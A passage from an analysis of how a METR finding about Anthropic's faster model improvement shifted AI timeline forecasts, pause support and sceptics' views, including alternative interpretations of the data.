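METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is a better test because it bears on both timelines and takeoff speed. It was the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, so the evidence did change a view on one of the debate's cruxes. Christiano's support for a pause shows that a change in timelines can also change which policy someone supports, though he hasn't attributed his change to METR's finding alone.

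Other people had less reason to change their minds, because their conclusions depend on something METR didn't measure. MIRI already wanted to stop, and an earlier date only makes stopping more urgent. Irving's case for slowing down didn't depend on an early date either. Ege Erdil doubts that better software alone can drive an explosion, and a doubled pace at one company doesn't show that it can. It is also weak evidence about how quickly institutions change, which matters most to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

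Some people also interpret the finding differently. For example, dprkay fitted a single jump and a gentler slope to the same data. Anyone who already doubted the loop could choose that interpretation without ignoring any published number.

Nobody can yet say how far sceptics in general have moved, because the Forecasting Research Institute's latest large survey took place in April and May, before METR's assessment. The clearest changes so far are among people who already took a strong feedback loop seriously. If sceptics also accept METR's figure, forecasts of dates should converge, but estimates of the risk of catastrophe could still diverge further, as Carla's and Dan's did.
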